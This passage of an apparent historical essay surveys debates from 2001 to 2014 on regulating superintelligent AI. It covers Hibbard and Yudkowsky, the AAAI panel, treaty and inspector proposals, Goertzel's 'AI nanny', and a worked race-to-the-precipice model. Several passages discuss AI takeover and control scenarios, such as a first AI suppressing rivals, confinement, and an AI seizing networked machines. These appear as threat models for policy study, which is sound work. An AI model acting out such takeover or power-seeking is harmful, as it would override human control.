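The objection does not apply to the limit on computing power, the exemptions, the chip locks, the restricted sales, the informers or the treaty. These measures have their own weaknesses, but a government could use them with a different safety standard or to gain time. The objection also does not rule out licensing if the applicant has to prove that a design is safe, because a regulator can reject a bad proof without knowing how to build a safe AI. If nobody can produce a good proof, the licensing system becomes a ban on private projects,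 at least for a while. Hibbard had called a ban impossible, but his strict version already included one on private work.

Yudkowsky told Hibbard that if he were inclined to pass regulations, which he was not, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture because it was "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety only by eliminating intelligence. Whoever was right, a law against a known danger requires less knowledge than a law that prescribes the one safe design. Yudkowsky wrote of AI theory in 2006 that it is "far easier to say what is wrong than what is right", and the same point is a reason to prefer prohibitions to compulsory designs.

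### Democracy and competence

The argument about democracy was the angriest part of the exchange. Samantha Atkins (2003) thought it absurd to trust the public on this. She wrote that the vast majority of Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra. Hibbard told critics of government in general that the public service includes many very clever people, such as those who worked on the Manhattan Project, and that calling them all stupid was an ignorant prejudice.

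Yudkowsky's more serious argument was that democracy has no "divine right" and does not make anyone infallible. He wrote that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows, and that a mistake about how an AI works will kill people whether or not they voted for it. He considered Hibbard's draft an example of this danger, since a legislature might well have found it humane and sensible.

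Hibbard thought that whichever institution created the Singularity would pass its own values on to the machines. An elected government under pressure from an active public movement answers to more people than a company or an army does. He also thought that people resist changes forced on them, and that anyone who wants a safe Singularity out of respect for humanity should also ask for its consent. He feared that if an AI grew quickly without eliminating governments at once, frightened states might go to war over it. Hibbard (2005) added in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* that social equality depends on people being roughly equal in intelligence, and that intelligent machines would end that rough equality.

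Yudkowsky mostly asked who knows how to build the machine, while Hibbard asked whom it would serve. A legislature may be poor at engineering and still have the best claim to decide between competing interests. It can also delegate the engineering to experts, as it does with nuclear power, but that requires experts who know how to do it. Yudkowsky said that in 2003 nobody did, including himself. His doubts about Congress therefore applied to SIAI too.

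Hibbard accused SIAI of contempt for ordinary people and said the debate reminded him of arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. The accusation was fair to make of Atkins's message. Yudkowsky's views were harder to classify. He thought most AI researchers understood the danger no better than Congress did, and he wanted an AI that represented all of humanity rather than the programmers, though he did not propose to ask people first.

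### Who would enforce SIAI's design?

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard argued that SIAI's advice to stay out of politics made sense only if SIAI built the first AI. He doubted that it could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the Pentagon. Even if it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government suppressed Davida's work because it threatened American codebreaking. The example also counts against Hibbard's confidence in regulation, since he conceded that the government had more or less given up suppressing cryptography after a flood of publications.

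The following May, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that a forthcoming conference at Stanford had no speaker who favoured regulating intelligent machines, and suggested James Hughes. Another list member advised him to submit questions instead. In one of them, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hibbard, 2006), he asked whether SIAI intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce SIAI's design without government action.

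SIAI also had the option of persuading the leading projects to adopt its ideas, as it had planned to do in 2001, but any project could refuse. In 2003, Yudkowsky ruled out forcing Friendly AI on an unwilling builder, writing "No way. Not a chance." The remaining option was to finish first and rely on the AI to deal with latecomers, which would mean a small private group making that choice for everyone else.

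SIAI later took the political problem more seriously. In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, called the political problem very hard and was not sure whether the technical problem was harder. He suggested getting governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he feared that this might start an arms race. Hibbard still ranked the political problems above the technical ones, and said that once people knew how to build safe AI, enforcing its use would be a political problem. Muehlhauser doubted that an educated public would make wise decisions about such a complicated subject, but added that experts might do just as badly. Hibbard answered that the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements had all had some success.

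## What researchers and lawyers proposed between 2008 and 2014

Few AI researchers read the mailing lists where Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued. The profession took up the subject in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the field's long-term future. Over the next six years, a few lawyers, economists and philosophers proposed treaties, review boards, government funding and a temporary robot government.

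### The AAAI panel

AAAI asked the panel to consider how and when AI might succeed, including the prospect of computers surpassing human intelligence, and what problems this would bring. It also asked whether researchers needed guidelines, and whether to create "policies that might constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems. Such policies would apply to the machines rather than their builders, so they resemble Asimov's laws more than legislation. AAAI's web page about the study, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, names twenty-five participants. Nearly all were computer scientists, and none came from SIAI or Bostrom's institute.

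The panel worked by email and telephone for several months and met in person in February 2009. That August its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, which reported on the work of three subgroups.

The subgroup on "pace, concerns, control" dealt with superintelligence. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and on rules for robots. Overall, they were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely different versions of it were.

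The same subgroup suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. This was premature, because nobody had a good basis for reassuring people about the idea if it still needed a definition. The interim report also contains no argument for the scepticism.

A subgroup on shorter-term challenges recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers between automatic and human control. It also worried about malicious software that could study its victims for a long time and then act in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but they wanted work on defences to start before one happened. The same reasoning supports early work on superintelligence, though the panel was much less receptive to that subject.

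The subgroup on ethics and law discussed who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and what happens when machines display feelings they don't have. It recommended more research, with help from ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. The interim report proposed no statute, agency or treaty for any of these problems, whether near-term or long-term.

The panel met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had already paused some experiments voluntarily, and federal guidelines followed in 1976. Horvitz and Selman said they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and admired their crisp report, but rejected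 the rest of the comparison. The biologists had needed to act urgently, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their own field somewhat disappointing, so AAAI did not adopt a moratorium, the most important feature of the biologists' precedent.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

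### The One Hundred Year Study

Stanford University began hosting a more permanent version of the panel. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the study's roots to the AAAI panel and its three groups. A new group of experts was to report every few years for a century. Peter Stone, a computer scientist who had served on the AAAI panel, chaired the group that wrote the first report, in 2016.

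Stone's group agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between uses. They expected various industries to need their own rules and wanted governments to acquire enough expertise to write them.

This is sensible advice about cars and medical software. But a machine that designs its own successor does not belong to transport, medicine or finance, so under this plan no regulator would be responsible for inspecting it. The definition problem is real, and Goertzel and Pitt had already argued in 2012 that nobody can draw a clear line between narrow and general AI. Still, a law can work without a perfect definition if it uses something measurable, as Hibbard had tried to do with operations per second.

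### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky had a different reason for avoiding politics. The draft chapter that had annoyed Hibbard in 2006 appeared two years later in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need:

- **Unanimous:** a single person or small group can defeat the strategy by refusing to go along. A worldwide ban fits this description if one hidden laboratory is enough to cause a disaster.
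- **Majoritarian:** the strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations.
- **Local:** the strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, but thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed if their supporters have decades to build a movement and defeat the opposing factions. They also need luck and a receptive public, and he warned that historians concentrate on the few movements that had an effect. He wrote that anyone unwilling to devote a whole life to such a strategy shouldn't bother, and that one life would not be enough anyway. Raising $100 million is hard, but he thought it was far easier than changing world politics.

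Yudkowsky also thought law would help if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Legislators could then require researchers to publish their safety strategies, or punish those whose machines did damage, and a few failures would not matter much. But he thought the first AI might improve itself too quickly for this to work. His preference for local strategies therefore depends on a hard takeoff as well as the difficulty of politics.

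In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed more than 300 works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in a wide variety of tasks. They called it a "frequently forgotten point" that making some AGIs safe is not enough, because somebody also has to make nearly all the others safe or prevent them from doing much harm. For one small project to solve the whole problem, its AI would have to do this itself, which is the plan that had alarmed Hibbard.

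Some policies also need only a few countries to cooperate. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, pointed out that Moore's law depends on the same few chip factories that Hibbard had wanted governments to control, and that nobody could build one in secret. The few countries with those factories could slow the improvement of computers everywhere without persuading the others. Anthony Berglas wanted to go further by outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

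### Treaties and inspectors

Opponents of regulation often cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman examined how nuclear technology differs from software that can think. Shulman co-wrote SIAI's 2010 overview with Yudkowsky and others, but he took arms control more seriously than SIAI had in 2001. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his argument, an intelligence explosion might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. Early AI systems could also help enforce an agreement by searching mass surveillance and wiretap data for signs of a forbidden project.

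In a later paper, Shulman suggested using machines as treaty inspectors. A state could let one into its most secret laboratory if the machine could report only whether it had found a violation. This would remove the worry about exposing secrets that had blocked inspections for biological weapons. In the treaty game between states A and B, such inspections would increase *d*, the chance of catching a cheat in time.

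But someone has to build the inspector, and both states have to trust it to report violations accurately and reveal nothing else. An inspector able to judge an advanced AI design would itself need careful checking, so the treaty would depend on a partial solution to the problem it was supposed to postpone. AI would also have to become good enough to inspect other AIs before anyone built a dangerous one.

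Other writers doubted that governments would reach an agreement at all:

- Mark Gubrud, who had introduced the term AGI, argued that automation would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder.
- James Miller, an economist, feared that a state losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike, even if retaliation would kill most of its own people.
- Goertzel and Pitt thought regulation might require an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility obvious to the public. Negotiating a treaty after that might take much longer than building the machine.

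Several writers had claimed that AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapon. Sotala and Yampolskiy were slightly more hopeful about detection, because advanced research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might reveal. MIRI researchers eventually proposed a treaty themselves in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

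### Who decides what is dangerous

Several proposals would have let a board of experts decide which research could proceed. In 2004 Richard Posner, an American federal judge, had suggested a law under which a federal board would review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox later proposed boards like those that oversee medical research at universities. These boards could supervise AGI research, limit its funding or ban it, while encouraging work on safety.

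Grant Wilson, a lawyer, wrote what Sotala and Yampolskiy thought was possibly the most detailed proposal up to then for regulating AGI. Under his proposed treaty, a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or some other research. If so, every member state would have to regulate that research or even temporarily prohibit it. Wilson also wanted ethical oversight of researchers, monitoring for abuse of dangerous technologies, and a way to oversee scientific publications.

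Wilson's approach avoids one difficulty with Joy's, because nobody has to list the forbidden research in advance. But the treaty has no effect until the experts are worried. If the AAAI panel had been Wilson's expert body in 2009, it would probably have found no reasonable level of concern about an intelligence explosion. A similar group might have decided differently five years later, but in a hard takeoff such a delay could be fatal.

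Hanson wanted the law to govern relations between people and machines. He argued that people should care less about what AIs want than about whether AIs obey the law and respect property. He compared AIs to young workers, who could in principle band together and take retirees' savings but don't. AIs might likewise let humanity retire on its savings.

Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that people could become unable to earn enough to live on, as happened to horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which a horse could compete with an engine no longer covered the cost of its feed. An AI could also ruin people without stealing anything, by persuading them to make a series of bad trades. Once machines become far more powerful than people, only other machines can enforce the law against them. Hanson's legal order would therefore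 need at least some AIs designed to reliably protect human interests.

### Paying for safety

In 2010 John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that the government should fund research on safe AI and leave AI development unrestricted. He thought a country could develop AI with much less infrastructure than it needs for nuclear weapons, so others might not notice. He also thought that if one country held back, its rivals might speed up to take the lead.

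His proposal needs only a budget and people who can judge grant applications, not an international agreement. But those people have to distinguish research that makes AI safer from ordinary AI research whose applications mention safety. Developers are also free to ignore the results. Congress had already ordered research on superhuman AI in the 2003 nanotechnology law without reserving any money for it.

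Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested funding safe AGI as a venture capitalist would, by backing promising teams and dropping those that made no significant progress. One risk is that a team may make faster progress on AGI than on safety, and that its backers may reward it for doing so.

In 2002, Bostrom had named the general principle differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. SIAI's selective support amounts to the second half of this principle. A hypothetical example shows why that half appealed to a small group. Suppose 900 researchers are working on AI, which needs 18,000 researcher-years, and 10 are working on a safety theory, which needs 400. AI will arrive in 20 years and the safety theory in 40. If 20 people move from AI to safety,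 AI still takes about 20 years, but the safety theory takes only about 13. To delay AI until the original 10 safety researchers finished, governments would have to halve the number of AI researchers worldwide for 40 years.

The example assumes everyone knows which work belongs on which side. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave cases where this is unclear. Better communication networks might give a dangerous AI more machines to take over, or they might make the world's computers more resistant to attack. One can argue for delaying AI development until philosophers and engineers know what a safe design looks like, or for building AI early, while computers are still primitive enough to keep progress gradual.

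Bostrom developed the principle in the strategy chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He conjectured that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, a temporary ban could change when technologies arrive, or in what order, but could not prevent them permanently. He preferred superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave in 2001. He also thought slower progress in computer hardware would be better because it would leave more time to work on control.

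Even so, the right order of development is hard to work out. Bostrom worried that research on copying human brains into computers, which might look safer than designing a mind from scratch, would first give engineers enough clues to build a brain-like AI that nobody understood. Such an AI could be worse than either a copied brain or a designed mind.

He wanted rival projects to collaborate, and proposed that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Developers could adopt this principle voluntarily at first, and governments could later write it into laws and treaties. Legislators would still have to decide what a developer must do to comply.

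### Goertzel's AI nanny

In 2012 Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to powerful surveillance systems and command a huge force of robots. It would help end disease, poverty and involuntary death, and would stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened humanity, including more advanced AI. After a fixed period, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

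The AI nanny would in effect enforce a temporary ban on superintelligence in every country. Joy's relinquishment and Sherman's pause had both lacked such an enforcer. But Goertzel and Pitt recognised that the nanny would have to come to power ethically, might behave unpredictably, and might be harder to build than an AI that improved itself dramatically. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the idea had some promise but doubted that the nanny's goals would be much easier to specify than those of an unrestricted AI, since it would have to stop rival machines without harming people. If nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence when the ban is due to end, the nanny must either hand over to an unsafe one or stay in power past its deadline.

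### A mathematical model of the race

Vinge had argued informally that competition rewards the least careful builder. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of the problem. It has these parts:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
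- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

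Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They began with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of finishing first rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to that team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain, *εse*/*µ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*, when

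*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, safety decreases with the number of teams and their enmity, and increases with the importance of skill.

If each team knows only its own capability, a similar calculation gives *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, or complete safety (*s* = 1) if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

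Take two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, and let *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

**No information.** Both teams choose *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. The stronger team wins, and there is no risk of disaster.

**Each team knows its own capability.** The formula becomes *s* = *c*/2, so the stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker one 0.45. The stronger team wins 0.6 to 0.45, with a 40 per cent risk of disaster.

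**Everyone knows everything.** The weaker team can see that it will lose if it is careful. It thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it drops all its precautions, which gives it a score of 0.9. The stronger team has to cut its own safety to about 0.3 to stay ahead, so it wins with a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

The teams are equally skilled in all three cases, and only their knowledge differs. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead improves its odds only slightly by cutting safety, and it takes an unnecessary risk whenever it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is narrowly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to take the lead, and the leader has to respond.

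Full information is not dangerous in every race. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.6, the leader could afford complete safety. With these values of *µ* and *e*, one race in four is that uneven. But close races are common enough to make full information the most dangerous case on average, as the formulas show for *µ* = 2:

| Average risk of disaster | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
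|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Three teams, *e* = 1** | 33% | 50% | 53% |

As an exception to this order, full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

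Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They also wanted to direct research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, a form of differential technological development. They thought that encouraging teams to share what they know, or to keep it secret, might help depending on the circumstances, but acknowledged that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

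Teams in the basic model cannot stop racing or make binding promises, and a treaty is meant to let them do both. The result about information may therefore not count against arms control, even though inspectors could reveal how close the rivals are. The model also has no regulator, but one is easy to add, for example through a law requiring the two teams with full information to maintain a safety level of at least 0.5.

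If both teams obey the law, the weaker team can score at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The stronger team can then stay ahead with a safety level of almost 0.8, so the risk of disaster falls from 70 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the winner is safer than the law requires. If only the stronger team obeys, it can score at most 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The weaker team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, which raises the risk to slightly more than 80 per cent, so Vinge was right about a law that binds only one competitor.

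Enforcing such a law would require an inspector who can measure *s*, and Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could. The model also assumes that every team understands the risk it is taking. A team that shared the AAAI panel's scepticism about losing control of AI might see little reason to take precautions, even if its rivals were friendly.

### The balance between policy and design

Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey online in December 2014 and did not have time to take proper account of *Superintelligence*. They divided the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on a machine and internal constraints on its motives. Their summary table has 34 entries:

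| Kind of proposal | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Societal** | 12 | Review boards, a ban on AGI |
| **External constraints** | 5 | Confinement in a virtual world |
| **Internal constraints** | 17 | Learning human values, formal proofs about a machine's behaviour |

Design proposals therefore outnumber societal ones by 22 to 12. Only four of the societal proposals are mainly about restricting or policing AI development: review boards, international surveillance, a ban on AGI and limits on hardware. Of the other eight, three are reasons to do nothing, including the argument that human extinction would not matter, and one is to encourage research on safe AGI, which funds more design work.

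These counts depend partly on how finely the survey divides each subject. Confinement gets four entries, while the review boards of Posner, Yampolskiy and Wilson share one. The two sides get about ten pages each. Sotala and Yampolskiy also knew many of the people they surveyed. Sotala worked at MIRI, Yampolskiy had proposed one of the review boards, and they thanked Hanson, Hibbard, Goertzel, Shulman, Miller, Berglas and Branwen for comments.

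They did not reject policy. For the medium term they considered five approaches most promising:

- regulation;
- enhancing people, for example by merging them with machines;
- confinement;
- "Oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions;
- motivational weaknesses, such as goals that are so easy to satisfy that the machine has little reason to seize power.

They supported regulation because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not know which form of regulation would work best. They dismissed relinquishment because they knew of no comparably useful technology that people had given up for good. For the long term, they chose only proposals for designing the machines themselves, either to learn human values or to have human-like minds. They agreed with the writers who considered funding research on safe AGI the primary solution.

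However, they admitted that confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses could help only a cautious team, because these measures don't stop another team from building an unsafe machine. Commercial or military competition would also tempt an AI's owners to loosen the measures. These three of the five medium-term favourites therefore needed a way to restrain other developers, and regulation was the only one of the five that might provide it.

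## Why technical questions came first: the explanations tested against the cases

People have offered at least seven reasons why early writers on superintelligence worked on design more than on law:

1. They expected a hard takeoff.
2. No AI of the relevant kind existed for anyone to inspect.
3. Nobody could check whether a developer was obeying a rule.
4. Restraint would hand the lead to somebody else.
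5. They distrusted legislatures, often because of libertarian politics.
6. There were few of them, with little money, and they knew more about programming than politics.
7. Mainstream AI researchers dismissed the subject, so policymakers would not listen.

Yudkowsky's case fits all of these explanations, so it can't show which is right. A better test of each explanation is to look at people who held the belief it relies on but still wanted laws, and people who didn't hold that belief but still showed no interest in laws.

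### Takeoff speed

Views on legal limits may have depended on how fast people expected takeoff to be. Vinge and Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff and rejected limits, while Hibbard and Sherman expected gradual change and wanted them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the fullest argument about speed in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computer tools could improve one another, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few great insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands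 of small ones from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did too little to speed up their own improvement.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. In a comment, Yudkowsky added some that he said other people often focused on. One was "trust-busting", in which the competitors or an outside force cap anyone's power. He noted that this depends on how well they can monitor and how quickly they can enforce the cap. Another was binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky project. He said he focused mostly on self-improvement and on advantages that accumulate. This is only one comment, but it shows that he knew what a policy approach would involve and had set it aside because of his view of takeoff.

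Hanson does not fit the pattern. He expected a soft takeoff but did not ask for licences or inspections. He advised anyone worried about a single winner to encourage whatever keeps competitors close together, such as information leaks and shared standards. The AAAI panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and proposed no statute either. A soft takeoff gives regulators time to act, but it also makes the danger look smaller, so people who expect one may see no need for regulation.

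Shulman is an exception in the other direction. He contributed a guest post on brain emulation and hard takeoff to the 2008 debate, and wrote about arms control the following year. He saw the prospect of an intelligence explosion as a reason for governments to cooperate.

### Nothing to inspect, and no way to check

The absence of a dangerous AI cannot explain why Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed, because it applied equally to both. Hibbard expected such machines to be decades away, but he wanted rules in place before they arrived.

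Nanotechnology is a better test. Nobody had built a self-copying device by 2000, but the Foresight Institute's guidelines already listed features that an inspector could check. Many of the same people were also thinking about AI. The nanotechnologists could write such rules because they had a fairly definite picture of the device, whereas AI theorists had no agreed picture of a mind. The lack of a design was therefore a greater obstacle to writing rules for AI than the lack of a machine.

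This helps explain why verification fits the cases better than most of the other explanations. Joy and Hibbard thought inspectors could catch violations, and both wanted legal limits. Yudkowsky thought inspectors could not judge what mattered, McGinnis thought a country might develop AI unnoticed, and neither wanted limits. Hughes is the exception, since he considered the idea of a "facility" irrelevant to AI research but still called for worldwide surveillance.

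But cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who already wants a law has good reason to look for something measurable, as Hibbard did when Yudkowsky challenged him. Yudkowsky had found something measurable himself, the counter that stops a program when it improves too quickly, but he never suggested that the law should require one, so doubts about verification can't have been his only objection.

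### Fear of rivals

Vinge, Kurzweil and McGinnis all argued that whoever holds back loses to someone who does not. But the same fear of rivals led others to recommend cooperation. Christine Peterson wanted an international nanotechnology project with arms-control verification. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who had modelled the race, recommended building trust and merging projects. Hibbard found the problem of hostile states "disturbing" but still wanted regulation. Fear of rivals is a good reason to oppose a law in one country, but it makes a treaty more attractive to anyone who believes the treaty would work.

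People who worked on design heard the same objection. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Shane Legg argued that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose. Yudkowsky replied that other AI builders said "If you delay, someone else will take the prize!" but that he had to put his rivals out of his mind to see what the problem required. Legg answered that Yudkowsky led one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so his work would probably not affect the future.

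In 2001, one of Yudkowsky's main objections to relinquishment was that less careful rivals existed. In 2008, he didn't treat this as an objection to slow, careful design. His reason was that winning with an unsafe AI was worthless, but that is also a reason for two countries to stop racing.

### Politics, skills and money

Distrust of legislatures works as an explanation in every main case in which someone's attitude is clear. Yudkowsky feared what Congress would do and opposed regulation. Hibbard, Hughes and Sherman had more faith in public institutions and wanted to use them. The explanation may be circular, because wanting a law is itself a sign of trusting lawmakers. Yudkowsky's distrust also depended on his technical views, since he expected Congress to forbid the features he thought made an AI safe.

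Libertarian politics is a weaker explanation than distrust. It fits Max More and much of the Extropians list, but Richard Posner, a judge famous for applying free-market economics to law, suggested a federal board that could forbid dangerous research. Vinge's argument against prohibition did not depend on lawmakers being bad, because he thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat.

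The explanation that skills led programmers to propose programs and lawyers to propose laws fits only some of the cases. Hughes taught public policy, Sherman was a legislator, and Grant Wilson, who drafted the most detailed treaty, was a lawyer. But the two most prominent calls for legal limits on AI before 2004 came from Joy and Hibbard, both computer scientists. McGinnis, a law professor, wanted the government to pay for research and leave development alone.

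There is better evidence on money, because Yudkowsky discussed it openly. A reader of his 2008 essay quoted a December 2002 statement in which he said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and would offer them his ideas, if anyone could find at least $100 million a year and resolve the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration. He gave this as the reason his institute was "for Artificial Intelligence". He had therefore picked AI partly because a small group could afford to work on it and no regulator stood in the way. Six years later he used the same figure when he argued that raising money is easier than changing world politics.

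A shortage of money explains why SIAI did not run a political campaign, but not why Yudkowsky argued that other people's campaigns would do harm. Hibbard had no political organisation either, yet he wrote his draft regulation in about three days.

### Dismissal by the AI profession

The AAAI panel's scepticism is good evidence that the profession did not take superintelligence seriously in 2009. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, without its baggage but perhaps also without some of its strengths.

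It is less clear that this dismissal closed the route to policy. Joy reached a national audience without the profession's support, Kurzweil testified before Congress, and Sherman got superhuman AI into a statute in the same year. SIAI could have approached a legislator who was already interested, but its early publications contain no plan to do so, and Yudkowsky had concluded in 2001 that legislation was the wrong tool. Dismissal better explains why the proposals went nowhere. A treaty like Wilson's, for example, could not have taken effect until a body of experts was worried.

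### Ten cases compared

The table applies each explanation to nine people and the AAAI panel. A tick means the case fits the explanation, a cross means the case counts against it, and a dash means the evidence is missing or unclear. The second column covers legal limits on developing AI, so McGinnis's research funding does not count.

| | Wanted legal limits? | Takeoff speed | Nothing to inspect | Cannot verify | Fear of rivals | Distrust of legislatures | Skills and money | Dismissal |
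|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vinge** | No | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Yudkowsky, 2001–2008** | No | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Hanson** | No | ✗ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| **McGinnis** | No | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✗ | ✓ |
| **AAAI panel** | No | ✗ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – |
| **Joy** | Yes | – | ✗ | ✓ | – | – | ✗ | ✗ |
| **Hibbard** | Yes | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| **Hughes** | Yes | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
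| **Sherman** | Yes, later | ✓ | ✗ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| **Shulman** | Considered treaties | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | – | – | ✗ |

The columns for "nothing to inspect" and "dismissal" are nearly identical because both conditions applied to almost everyone. They may explain why the subject produced so little law, but they cannot explain which people wanted law. Verification and distrust of legislatures have the best records, with one cross between them, though both columns also have many dashes. Vinge's three best-supported ticks are for takeoff speed, fear of rivals and his lack of a political role. Similar beliefs led Yudkowsky to a theory of safe design, but Vinge offered no such theory and instead recommended making people smarter. A reason to reject law was therefore not enough to lead someone to work on friendliness, and Yudkowsky also needed to believe that a small group could solve the design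 problem.

Ten cases are too few for statistics, and many of the table's entries are matters of judgement. The people in the table are also unusual because they wrote about the question at all.

The explanations also date from different times. Vinge stated the argument about rivals in 1993. Yudkowsky gave verification, distrust of Congress and the weakness of small groups as reasons in 2001, and linked his strategy to takeoff speed in 2008. These statements are good evidence of what he thought, though people sometimes argue for a choice they have already made on other grounds. Hibbard attributed his opponents' views to libertarian suspicion, but they described their own reasons differently. The idea that dismissal blocked policy work came mainly from later accounts.

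### Grace's account of why slowing down was ignored

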